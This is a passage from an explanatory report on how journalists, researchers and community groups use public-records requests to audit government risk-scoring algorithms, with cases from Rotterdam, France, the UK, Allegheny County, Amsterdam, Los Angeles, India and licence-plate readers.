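Citing privacy, the city refused to release the training data. Instead, it sent a web page with charts showing how common each value of each variable was. When the reporters inspected the page's code, they found the individual rows behind the charts. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they described real people. The city admitted that this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data. The reporters had already moved it to secure storage and, after consulting privacy experts and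 lawyers, decided to delete it only after publication.

### What the Rotterdam tests found

Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a sequence of up to nine questions, such as whether the person was female, and the answers led to a number. The model combined these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody could work out the effect of one trait by reading 500 trees, so Braun and colleagues ran experiments to test it.

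For each of the 315 variables, they first compared the scores of real people in the training data who did and didn't have a trait. They then made copies of the data in which only that trait differed, as in the ClaimCheck example. They treated the highest 10% of scores as high risk, following the city's own code. These are some of the results:

| Trait | Comparing real people | Changing only the trait |
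|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data | The figure was 1.09 for a parent with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Having a child explained only part of the gap between parents and other people. The rest came from circumstances that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Comparing real people understated the effect of gender, because other differences between women and men partly offset it. When Braun and colleagues repeated the tests on synthetic data, men were slightly more likely than women to be rated high risk until everything except gender was the same.

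About 20 variables measured language, which was the strongest proxy for ethnicity the reporters could find. They set all the variables for Dutch proficiency to poor in one copy of the data and to strong in another. People in the first copy were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk. Changing one language variable at a time would have missed much of this effect, because the city recorded the same difficulty in several variables.

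Age had the largest effect on the score. Changing it alone moved the average from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. The model's estimate of the effect of age was therefore based on very few examples of the people who scored highest.

The reporters also changed several traits at once. When they made everyone in the data a migrant mother, the model rated more than 26% as high risk, over five times as many as when they made everyone a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people may have had combinations of traits that are rare in real life, such as being over 60 with a young child, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the finding that the model rated migrant mothers as high risk more often.

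The internal documents contained information that couldn't be learned from the model file. The city's evaluation had found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In random checks, investigators found that about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. A 50% improvement would raise that to about 32%, so most investigations would still find nothing wrong. The code also included a script for checking whether the model picked too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

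Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have identified the bias before using the model, by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. The language variables support this argument. But a list of variables doesn't show how much each one affects the result. The tests found that whether a person was single had little effect, though a reader could reasonably have worried about seeing it on Rotterdam's list. The length of a person's current or most recent relationship had a much larger effect.

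Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, which it called "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable". It said it had changed the choice of variables four times and suspended the model in 2021 after its own tests found bias it couldn't remove. According to the WIRED story, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had also warned that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city agreed that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background but declined to share details of the replacement it was building.

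The leaked rows didn't include the results of the investigations, so the reporters could show that young people scored higher than older people, but not whether the model wrongly flagged them more often. The city's admission of bias makes this gap less important, but the error rates are still missing.

### France's retired formulas

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), scores recipients between 0 and 1. A score closer to 1 means a higher probability that the agency has overpaid the person, according to a translated court application against the system (Amnesty International, 2024). The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2022) requested the details of the algorithm, saying that the documents already online contained little or no information about the variables and their weights.

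CNAF released two formulas that it had used between 2010 and 2018 but withheld the current one, arguing that people could use it to avoid checks. That argument didn't apply to the older formulas because the agency had stopped using them.

The older formulas were much simpler than Rotterdam's 500 trees. A document from the French Assemblée nationale explains that each of a person's characteristics had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The program added these together to get a raw score, then converted it to a number between 0 and 1. The standard method for this kind of conversion is the logistic function:

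score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw score))

With this function, the same coefficient changes some people's scores more than others'. Adding 0.89 to the raw score raises a final score of 0.20 to 0.38, but raises one of 0.90 only to about 0.96. An auditor who tested just one invented claimant could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a trait usually affects the score.

La Quadrature du Net invented profiles of several typical recipients and calculated their scores. In November 2023 it reported that having a low income, being unemployed, living in a poor neighbourhood and spending a large share of income on rent all raised the score. This method requires no real person's data, and a group that has the formula can use it on an ordinary computer. However, it can't show how many real people fit those profiles or what the agency's investigators found.

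CNAF has reason to look more closely at some of these households, because benefits that depend on income or living arrangements require more declarations and so create more opportunities for error. A formula designed to detect overpayments will tend to flag people who receive such benefits. The legal question is whether this justifies checking poor people and single parents more often.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

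On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In their published reply brief, they argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination.

Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) announced that the written stage would close at the end of that month and that the group expected a hearing in the spring. The group wanted the French court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer could affect similar systems in other countries.

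By then the organisations had an internal CNAF study from 2025. Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reports that CNAF acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects in the study, and that the organisations sent the study to the court in December. An agency's own finding can be more useful than an outside simulation, because the agency has real people's data and knows which version of the algorithm it used.

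On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the source code of a new model it had begun using that month. According to La Quadrature du Net's February brief (2026), CNAF was still defending the secrecy of the code in court five days later and did not mention the publication. Publishing the rules now in use is hard to reconcile with the argument that fraudsters would exploit them if they were public.

The switch also meant that CNAF no longer used the 2018 model, which it had been using when the lawsuit began. The reason for releasing the two older formulas should therefore apply to that one too. La Quadrature du Net requested it on 28 January and had received no reply when it wrote the brief, although the newest formula was already public.

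The new model uses 17 variables about the household, its income, its benefits and changes to its file, according to the minutes of an October ethics committee meeting (CNAF, 2025). In tests between April and July 2025, it was better than the 2018 model at finding cases with overpayments of at least €600 over six months. Better targeting could mean fewer pointless checks, but it doesn't prove that the model treats groups fairly. The committee's November minutes state that the burden is on CNAF to prove that its models don't discriminate.

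### The UK department's fairness analysis

The Department for Work and Pensions has never released the code of its Advances Model for Universal Credit loans, so outsiders know about the model's bias only from the department's own fairness analysis of February 2024. The Public Law Project obtained that analysis through a freedom of information request.

According to The Guardian's *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (2024), the model incorrectly selected people from some groups more than others, showing bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for bias by race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, pregnancy or gender reassignment.

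The released copy left out details such as which age groups and nationalities the model wrongly selected most often. The department said these details could help people game the system. A 60-year-old claimant could learn that age affected the errors, but not whether the model wrongly selected older or younger people more often. The omissions also made the result harder to use in a discrimination complaint, because a complainant has to show that their own group was worse off.

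Even if organised fraudsters could exploit some of those details, the department could have released the direction of the bias for disability or marital status while withholding it for nationality. Or it could have published older figures after changing the model.

The department said continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate, partly because a person makes the final decision. Human review is a safeguard only if caseworkers can recognise a mistaken flag. Even then, a claimant wrongly picked for a check may wait longer for money they need to cover a gap in income.

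Later disclosures, such as the redacted impact assessments for other fraud models, have added little that an auditor can use. The department gave no figures by group in its October 2026 reply to Ben Spencer MP, so outsiders can't tell whether the disparities found in 2024 have grown or shrunk.

### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families when someone calls its hotline to report possible child neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. It gives a score from 1 to 20, which staff see when deciding whether to investigate.

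*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of the tool by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights cases. The county supplied the data, so the researchers didn't need to infer how the tool worked from published scores or match people to court files.

The audit treated technical settings as policy choices. One was how to combine several children's scores into a single household score, for which the tool used the highest. If three children in a family scored 6, 9 and 17, for example, staff would see 17, while the average would be about 11. Larger families are more likely to have at least one high score, so using the highest can raise their household scores even if no variable measures family size.

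Another choice was to use some records of past contact with public services, such as juvenile probation and mental health care, however old they were. A parent who was on probation at 15 can't remove that record at 35. The researchers also noted that families who use public services leave more records in county databases than families who pay for private care. An auditor could test the effect of old records by deleting them and recalculating the score, but the effect of this difference in record-keeping is harder to test because the records of private care aren't in the data.

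County officials and the tool's designers have argued that call screeners made inconsistent decisions before they had the tool, and that a score helps them use information they would otherwise have no time to read. The audit doesn't refute either claim, but it shows that the county made choices about families while designing the software, and that other reasonable choices would have changed which families staff saw as high risk.

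### Amsterdam's experiment

Amsterdam gave reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw several versions of its Smart Check model, along with data on how it had evaluated real applicants. The model scored welfare applications to decide which needed further investigation. Its designers had tried to prevent the problems found in Rotterdam. It used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age.

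The city's tests found that the first version of the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The model never used nationality, so changing an applicant's nationality couldn't have changed the score. But other characteristics can carry the same information, as with part-time work in the ClaimCheck example. The city then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model than others, and the gap shrank.

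In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), MIT Technology Review's account, reports that the bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The pilot also failed to show that the model was better than caseworkers, and the city dropped the project that November.

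The Amsterdam data, unlike the Rotterdam files, showed which flags had been mistakes. The city's cooperation also let reporters track the bias from one version of the model to the next. In Rotterdam, they had fought for a year over a model that the city had already suspended. However, Amsterdam was willing to open up a system it was proud of, and it later abandoned that system, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how a city would treat a request for a model it wanted to keep.

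### Old versions and human decisions

Agencies often change a model before outsiders can test it. Feathers notes that six years passed between Rotterdam's first use of its model and the full public account of how it worked. The city retrained the model every year, and the reporters had only the version used in 2020 and 2021. About 70% of its variables had also been in the 2017–18 version, so many of the same problems probably existed earlier, but the size of each effect could have differed.

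France's rules can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to the formula. In its presentation of the new model, CNAF (2026) explains that employers now print on payslips the amount that benefit recipients must declare. If this prevents many honest mistakes, a characteristic that used to predict overpayments may stop doing so. A test of the 2014 formula can't measure that change, however accurately it reproduces the old scores.

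Code also doesn't show what officials do with a score. Under France's 2018 model, CNAF left 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or higher unchecked for twelve months, according to the November ethics committee minutes (CNAF, 2025). The committee took this as a sign that decisions to investigate weren't automatic, but the agency may also have had too few investigators. Either way, an auditor who assumed that every high score led to a check would overestimate the number of checks.

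Agencies also check many people for reasons other than a model's score. The scoring model accounts for 26% of the fraud that the French agency detects. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports, in announcing a separate lawsuit, that police requests lead to several thousand benefit checks a year, which nobody could find by reading the model's formula. Rotterdam used random samples and investigated particular groups, such as single men, alongside its model, which is how Oran came under investigation.

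Caseworkers can make a model's disparities smaller as well as larger. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny County staff with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and the staff's decisions reduced it to nine points. An audit of the model alone would therefore have overstated the racial gap in investigations, and measuring how much staff reduced it requires both the scores and the decisions.

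For this reason, Amnesty International recommends studying the people and institutions around a system as well as its technology. A requester who gets a model file can also ask for the instructions given to caseworkers, the dates each version was in use, and records of every case in which staff ignored or overruled a score. Those records may be easier to get than the code, since an agency can count overrides without revealing a formula.

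## How released data reaches the people it describes

Under public-records laws, agencies release files to whoever requests them. Newsrooms, legal charities and university researchers obtained most of the data behind the audits of COMPAS, ICE's risk tool and Europe's welfare systems, and the law generally didn't require them to share their findings with the people in the files.

Many people don't know there is anything to look for. Lin, Schwanke and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,566 residents of the Pennsylvania county that scores families for child neglect, and reported the results in *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*. Only 8% had heard of an algorithm that the county or the city of Pittsburgh used to help make decisions. But when the researchers showed them a list of local tools, about two-thirds recognised at least one, most often traffic lights that adjust to traffic.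 Some residents, like the city staff in Seattle, may have known about a tool without thinking of it as an algorithm. People who dealt with local government were 2.8 times as likely to know of an algorithm as people who didn't, though most still knew of none.

### The work between a release and a finding

Even a group that obtains the right file has to do a lot of work before it can use it:

| Work | What it involves | Example |
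|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Joining separate tables, removing duplicates and fixing errors | ProPublica had to match Broward County's risk scores to court records |
| Decoding | Finding out what each column and code means | A count of guns traced to police forces needs four different codes |
| Checking | Comparing the data with other records and with what people remember | Kocher compared old and new ICE releases month by month |
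| Translating | Explaining the result in ordinary words, and in the languages people speak | Reporters turned Rotterdam's model into a tool that Ceelie could use |
| Hosting | Keeping the files and code lists online without exposing anyone | The Deportation Data Project posts ICE's releases |

Reporters and academics do most of the analysis of released data because they have the training, the software and the paid time. A mistake at the first step can undermine the rest. Suppose a claimants' group receives 300 rows from ClaimCheck, the invented fraud-scoring system, and announces that the city flagged 300 people. If ClaimCheck flagged some of them in two different years, the rows might describe only 200 people, and the city could use the error to dismiss the whole finding.

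Community members can often check released data better than outside analysts can. A claimant can see that the city recorded the wrong number of children, and a tenant may notice that a building is missing from the file.

Several groups have written guides for people without technical training. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, by Katell and colleagues, has a flowchart for working out whether a government technology is an algorithmic system, a list of questions about how it could fail or discriminate, and an interactive demonstration of facial recognition. The researchers first planned it for government employees, but a civil-rights organisation they worked with persuaded them to write for community organisers.

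Data scientists who reviewed drafts of the toolkit wanted exact terms such as "clustering" and "classification", but these terms overwhelmed the community members. The finished toolkit can help a group decide what to ask an official, but the group would still need someone to analyse a spreadsheet.

### Shared files and public archives

When one organisation cleans and explains a dataset, hundreds of others can use it without repeating the work. The Deportation Data Project does this for US immigration records. It requests files from the government, sues for some of them, and posts them free with guides to the columns and warnings about known problems. A local newspaper or an immigrants' group can then count arrests without filing a request and waiting years for an answer.

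The files are still hard to use for anyone who has never worked with a large table. ICE also removes names and A-Numbers, so relatives can't look up a detained person in the files and have to get that person's own file instead. The project can post only what ICE releases, so the data that local groups receive has the same gaps, such as the empty county column of March 2026.

Newcomers can save work by copying successful requests from archives such as MuckRock and WhatDoTheyKnow. *Results and reports from Institutionalizing Operation LASER* (Harris, 2017), for example, is a request to the Los Angeles police for every evaluation of one of their predictive policing programs, and MuckRock still displays the correspondence. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that opposed the same program, keeps its own archive of records it has received, along with a teach-in presentation. It has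 also held an in-person clinic where people could bring draft requests and questions about the law.

### Operation LASER in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began Operation LASER in 2011 to reduce gun and gang violence. One part of the program directed patrols to particular places. The other gave points to individuals and put those with the most on a list of "Chronic Offenders" for officers to seek out.

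On 10 May 2017 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition asked the LAPD for the program's selection criteria, its grant applications and evaluations, the databases it searched, and every bulletin the police had issued about a Chronic Offender. The department missed the legal deadline, asked for 14 more days, and then promised the records by 29 July. According to the coalition's *Verified CPRA Petition*, the department had sent nothing by February 2018, when the coalition sued.

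Some documents arrived after that, though The Intercept (2018) reported in May that the coalition was still waiting for records on the program's funding and data sources. The coalition published a report that month and asked the police department's inspector general to investigate. In July the civilian Police Commission held a public meeting on data-driven policing, where the coalition and the ACLU spoke against the programs. The commission ordered the investigation in August.

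The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes the points system. From 2017, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, every arrest for a violent crime in the past two years, and every incident involving a gun, plus one point for each "quality police contact". So a gang member on probation with four such contacts could have 14 points without any arrests for violent crime. In the CBS News story *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing, even after scrapping controversial program*, Jamie Garcia of the coalition said that every interview card an officer filled out added a point, so being stopped kept people on the list. Police staff told the inspector general that only contacts involving a gun counted, but the written rules did not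 define "quality police contact".

The inspector general had direct access to the database, which held 637 people. It showed that the police often ignored their own system:

- Police had entered 112 people with no points at all.
- Detailed points existed for only 255 people, and 44% of those had one arrest for violence or none.
- Five of the eight police areas that the inspector general's staff visited had picked people on informal referrals from officers.

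The database did not record race, so the staff looked it up for the 233 active cases. About 53% were Latino and 31% were Black, compared with 49% and 34% of people arrested for serious violent crimes. The inspector general therefore did not find that the list over-represented either group relative to arrests. But police decisions affect who is arrested as well as who goes on a list, so the comparison can't rule out bias in both.

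The Los Angeles police ended LASER in April 2019. Their spokesman said the data were "inconsistent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), which matches the inspector general's findings. The chief still defended data-driven policing.

The coalition's campaign probably helped end the program, because it had asked for the investigation that exposed the program's flaws. The police also stopped using the Chronic Offender database soon after the July meeting, without telling the public. The released records contributed less, because the most damaging figures came from a database the coalition had never received, and its records lawsuit had not gone to trial when the program closed. In an account republished by Black Agenda Report, the coalition wrote that the records it used to explain the programs arrived after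 the programs had ended.

PredPol, the department's other predictive policing program, ended in April 2020. The department blamed its budget during the pandemic, according to Inverse. That same month, the department launched Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which the coalition regards as a continuation of the old programs.

### Lucy Parsons Labs in Chicago

Lucy Parsons Labs, a volunteer group in Chicago, has members who can analyse records themselves. Freddy Martinez, one of its founders, sued the Chicago police in 2014 for records on cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to locate phones. The group then used public-records requests to find out how the police paid for such equipment.

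In 2016 members of the group wrote about the results with a journalist for the *Chicago Reader*, a local newspaper. The police had taken in nearly $72 million since 2009 by seizing cash, cars and other property, and had kept about $47 million of it. They had spent some of the money on surveillance equipment, outside the budget that the city council debates each year. Because the members had requested the records, read them and helped write the story, they didn't have to depend on an outside expert to decide what mattered.

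The requests concerned money and didn't reveal how any algorithm treated people. But payment records can show that a system exists, and agencies often find them harder to withhold than code. The group has also published advice on filing requests. Its technical members were not necessarily the people whose cars the police had taken, so even a local group like this may need to work to involve those people.

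### India's public hearings

In 1994, villagers in the Indian state of Rajasthan checked government data together. The state hired poor people for public works such as roads and small dams, and local officials recorded each worker's days and pay on lists called muster rolls. Workers complained that officials paid them less than the legal wage and kept the difference. The officials replied that the rolls showed otherwise, but refused to let anyone see them.

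A workers' and farmers' organisation, the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, obtained copies of some records and held its first public hearing in the village of Kot Kirana that December. India had no national right-to-information law, so the organisation depended partly on a sympathetic official for the copies. Activists read the entries aloud to a crowd, many of whom could not read, and asked the people named whether the entries were true. Villagers recognised the names of people who had died or moved away. Others said they had never worked on a project that had supposedly paid them.

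Suppose a roll records that Kamla worked for 12 days and received 264 rupees. Kamla can say that she worked for eight days and received 120. Her neighbours can confirm that she was away for the other four, and anyone can walk to the site and see whether the dam exists. None of them needs statistical training. The method works because the record includes names, which an agency would normally remove before releasing data about individuals.

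The hearings grew into a campaign that helped win a state right-to-information law in 2000 and a national one in 2005. India's rural jobs law of 2005 required village assemblies to carry out regular "social audits" of the work. The economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen studied official audit reports from the state of Andhra Pradesh and found that the amount lost per case of wage fraud fell modestly, while fraud over building materials, which villagers find harder to detect, increased. They attributed these mixed results to higher officials often failing to punish the people the audits caught.

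People could use the same method to check part of an algorithmic system. ClaimCheck claimants could request their own files and see whether the city had recorded their rent, address and family correctly. They could check privately and share only the number of errors, since few people would want a crowd to hear about their depression or debts. But no one could tell from memory whether a score of 0.71 was correct, or whether the system scored women more harshly than men.

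*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a related approach in Missouri, where the state planned to use an algorithm to allocate home care. Legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients. The group could then estimate how the algorithm would affect those patients before the state had any outcome records to release.

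### Licence-plate readers

In 2025 and 2026, residents across the United States filed public-records requests to find out how police were using automated licence-plate readers. These cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and software reads the plate and records features such as the make, colour and bumper stickers. Police can then look up a vehicle's past movements. One company, Flock Safety, has contracts with over 5,000 cities, according to Inside Investigator.

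The systems produce two very different kinds of record:

| Record | What it shows | Whom it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Images and scans | Where and when each vehicle passed a camera | Every driver |
| Search logs | Who searched the system, when, and the reason they gave | Police who misused it, and drivers if plate numbers are left in |

Most of the revelations came from the second kind. According to EFF, logs and related records showed that agencies had used the cameras for immigration enforcement and to investigate an abortion. Route Fifty's *Arizona Senate panel advances bill that shields police surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that police in Glendale, Arizona, had entered a slur against Romani people when making a search. A log records only the reason the officer typed, so careful misuse is harder to detect than careless misuse. An officer looking up a former partner, for example,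 could enter "investigation".

Requests for images led to a series of court cases in Washington state. In April 2025, Jose Rodriguez asked the city of Stanwood for an hour of footage. Stanwood and another city, Sedro-Woolley, asked a court to declare that images on the servers of Flock, the camera vendor, were not public records unless police downloaded them. The judge ruled against the cities, which had paid for the cameras and used them for government purposes. If the cities had won, agencies could have kept almost any record from the public by storing it with a vendor.

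Rodriguez still didn't get the footage, because the cities had let the system delete it while their lawyers considered the request. Flock images often last only 30 days, which is about as long as many agencies take to reply. Anyone requesting them should use the first line of the request to ask the agency to preserve them immediately.

In February 2026 another judge ruled in Rodriguez's favour against the city of Everett. The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026) noted that courts in two other counties had disagreed with each other. The state legislature settled the question with a law that took effect on 30 March. According to MRSC's *Closing the Blinds*, a legal commentary for local governments, the law exempts all data that the cameras collect and probably covers requests that were already pending.

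The Washington law leaves the search logs open to the public, with identifiers such as plate numbers partly blacked out, according to the Association of Washington Cities (2026), which worked with legislators on the bill. This is a reasonable compromise because residents can check on the police without being able to follow their neighbours' cars. The law also allows the camera data to be used for "bona fide research" if identifying details are removed, so a university may be able to study whether the cameras cluster in poor neighbourhoods, while the people who live there can't get the data to check for themselves.

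For more than five years, the Massachusetts state police refused to give the ACLU of Massachusetts their search logs and the locations of their license plate cameras, arguing that release would endanger infrastructure and investigations. In September 2026, a judge found that they had not justified this and ruled that they must release the records without the plate numbers, according to the ACLU's *Massachusetts Court Rules State Police Must Disclose License Plate Reader Locations* (2026).

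EFF warns that lawmakers across the country are proposing or passing public-records exemptions that would cover even general figures on how often police scan plates and share the results. Illinois's 2025 exemption already covers any analysis of the State Police's data. When a website began collecting released search logs, Flock responded by telling its police customers that it was working on "redaction capabilities", according to *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, a post by Have I Been Flocked, whose activists publish such logs.

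A case in Boulder, Colorado, may decide whether drivers can see the images of themselves. William Freeman asked the police for Flock's pictures of his own vehicle, and they refused. The judge let his claim go ahead in Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued on 18 November. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Freeman has not yet won access to the pictures. Families share cars, so an abusive husband could use a right to see pictures of his own vehicle to find out where his wife had been.

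### When publication hurts people

The worst-known harm from releasing scores followed the *Los Angeles Times*'s publication of ratings for about 6,000 named primary school teachers in August 2010. The paper had obtained the school district's data through a public-records request and rated the teachers with a value-added model, like the one in New York whose code Cathy O'Neil could not get. One teacher rated below average died by suicide the next month. His family said the rating had upset him, though nobody can know how much it contributed to his death.

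Education researchers Derek Briggs and Ben Domingue reanalysed the data and found that a reasonable change to the model would have moved more than half of the teachers into a different category for reading. New York City released its own ratings of about 18,000 teachers in 2012. In English, a typical teacher's plausible ranks spanned 53 percentile points, so a teacher rated at the 50th percentile might have belonged anywhere from about the 24th to the 76th. Newspapers published the names anyway, and reporters went to the home of a woman one paper had called the worst teacher in the city.

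To test the model, outsiders needed only the scores, the pupils' results and an arbitrary code in place of each teacher's name. Parents did have an interest in knowing how good their children's teachers were, and supporters of publication argued that the school districts had ignored the scores for years. New York's legislature later allowed only parents to see named ratings, and a California appeals court ruled in 2014 that Los Angeles could withhold the names.

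Rajasthan's muster rolls also named people, but villagers could correct a false entry on the spot, while a teacher had no way to prove that a statistical estimate was wrong. A group that receives named scores should therefore be far more reluctant to publish them than to publish a list of payments.

The coalition's request in Los Angeles carried a similar risk. A Chronic Offender bulletin could include a person's photograph, address, nickname, arrests and supposed gang. If the police had released the bulletins unredacted and the coalition had posted them online, employers and rivals could have found the people it was trying to protect. A group can avoid this by asking for bulletins with the personal details blacked out, or by keeping the originals offline.

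Officials can also retaliate. The journalist Ben Camacho obtained photographs of thousands of Los Angeles police officers from the city, and the coalition used them to build a searchable website in 2023. According to LAist, the city had mistakenly included officers in sensitive assignments, though they weren't identified as such in the files. Some officers said they feared revenge from criminals they had helped prosecute.

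On 5 April the city sued Camacho to get the photographs back, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. It also sued the coalition. In a second legal action, the city tried to make Camacho and the coalition cover any money it might owe the officers, but a judge dismissed it, according to Courthouse News. The city eventually agreed to pay $300,000 towards their legal costs, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The officers' fears deserved to be taken seriously, but the city had made the mistake, and a group without free lawyers might have taken down the website on the first day.

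Outsiders may also use a community's data or effort and give nothing back. Garcia complained to MuckRock that the inspector general's report on LASER never mentioned that the community had asked for it, and that it ignored the harm to the people on the list (*Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*). The coalition has since published pamphlets criticising academics who work on policing data. A group that needs a university's help can agree with the researchers in advance who will keep the files, who can read the findings before publication, and when the researchers will present them to the group. The agreement should also say that the group cannot change a result it dislikes.

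### How often disclosure leads to change

Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms used by governments and companies in the United States and elsewhere. In 24 of them (60%), an organisation had stopped using the algorithm in at least one place. This figure can't be read as a campaign's chance of success, because the researchers chose cases with enough public information to reconstruct what happened, and campaigns that nobody reported on may well have failed more often. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned even if other customers kept using it, as happened with PredPol.

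The study also does not measure the effect of public-records requests. Some of the 40 campaigns used them, while others began with a news story, a court case or a complaint on social media. Few organisations explained why they had dropped an algorithm, and the researchers suspect that money mattered in cases where the organisations publicly mentioned only harm.

The order of events can be misleading even in a well-documented case. Pittsburgh began testing crime-prediction software in February 2017 without telling the public. People learned of it in October 2018, when Carnegie Mellon University researchers working with the city published an evaluation. Students there then filed a records request, which revealed that nobody had properly consulted the neighbourhoods involved. In June 2020 the city announced that it no longer used the software, and in September the council banned predictive policing.

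The ban came after the records request, but also after a petition with 3,600 signatures and the mass protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. The records gave the campaign a specific complaint. They had not been enough to stop the software in the previous year and a half, so the protests probably led the council to act when it did.

The Oregon case is stronger evidence that publicity can have an effect. The state's human services department dropped a child-welfare algorithm two weeks after an Associated Press story about a similar tool, and after a US senator had contacted the department about racial bias. The pilot had been running for four years, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Rotterdam, by contrast, suspended its fraud model in 2021, before reporters obtained the model file, so their tests could not have caused the decision.

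Licence-plate readers may eventually allow a better comparison, because thousands of cities use Flock's cameras and only some have released their logs. Fortune (2026), citing a count by the campaign group DeFlock, reported that by August 2026 more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions had cancelled, suspended, rejected or switched off the cameras that year. That is roughly 1% of the number of cities with contracts. The ACLU of Massachusetts counts at least 25 such municipalities in that state over 18 months, and says disclosures from public-records requests fuelled many of the local campaigns. Testing that claim would require comparing cities whose logs were released with similar cities whose logs were not. Cities with strong opposition are also more likely to receive requests, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of releasing the logs.

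Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations that abandoned an algorithm never reconsidered the decisions it had influenced. But Britain replaced the exam grades that an algorithm had assigned in 2020, and a settlement in Idaho restored the care budgets of disabled people whose benefits an algorithm had cut. The Idaho lawyers spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach that settlement.

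A records request can help reach the people affected even if it comes too late to change the system. Outsiders can't contact the people in an anonymised file, but the agency still knows who they are. A community group can ask how many people the system flagged, how many of those cases the agency has reviewed, and whether it has written to the people concerned.
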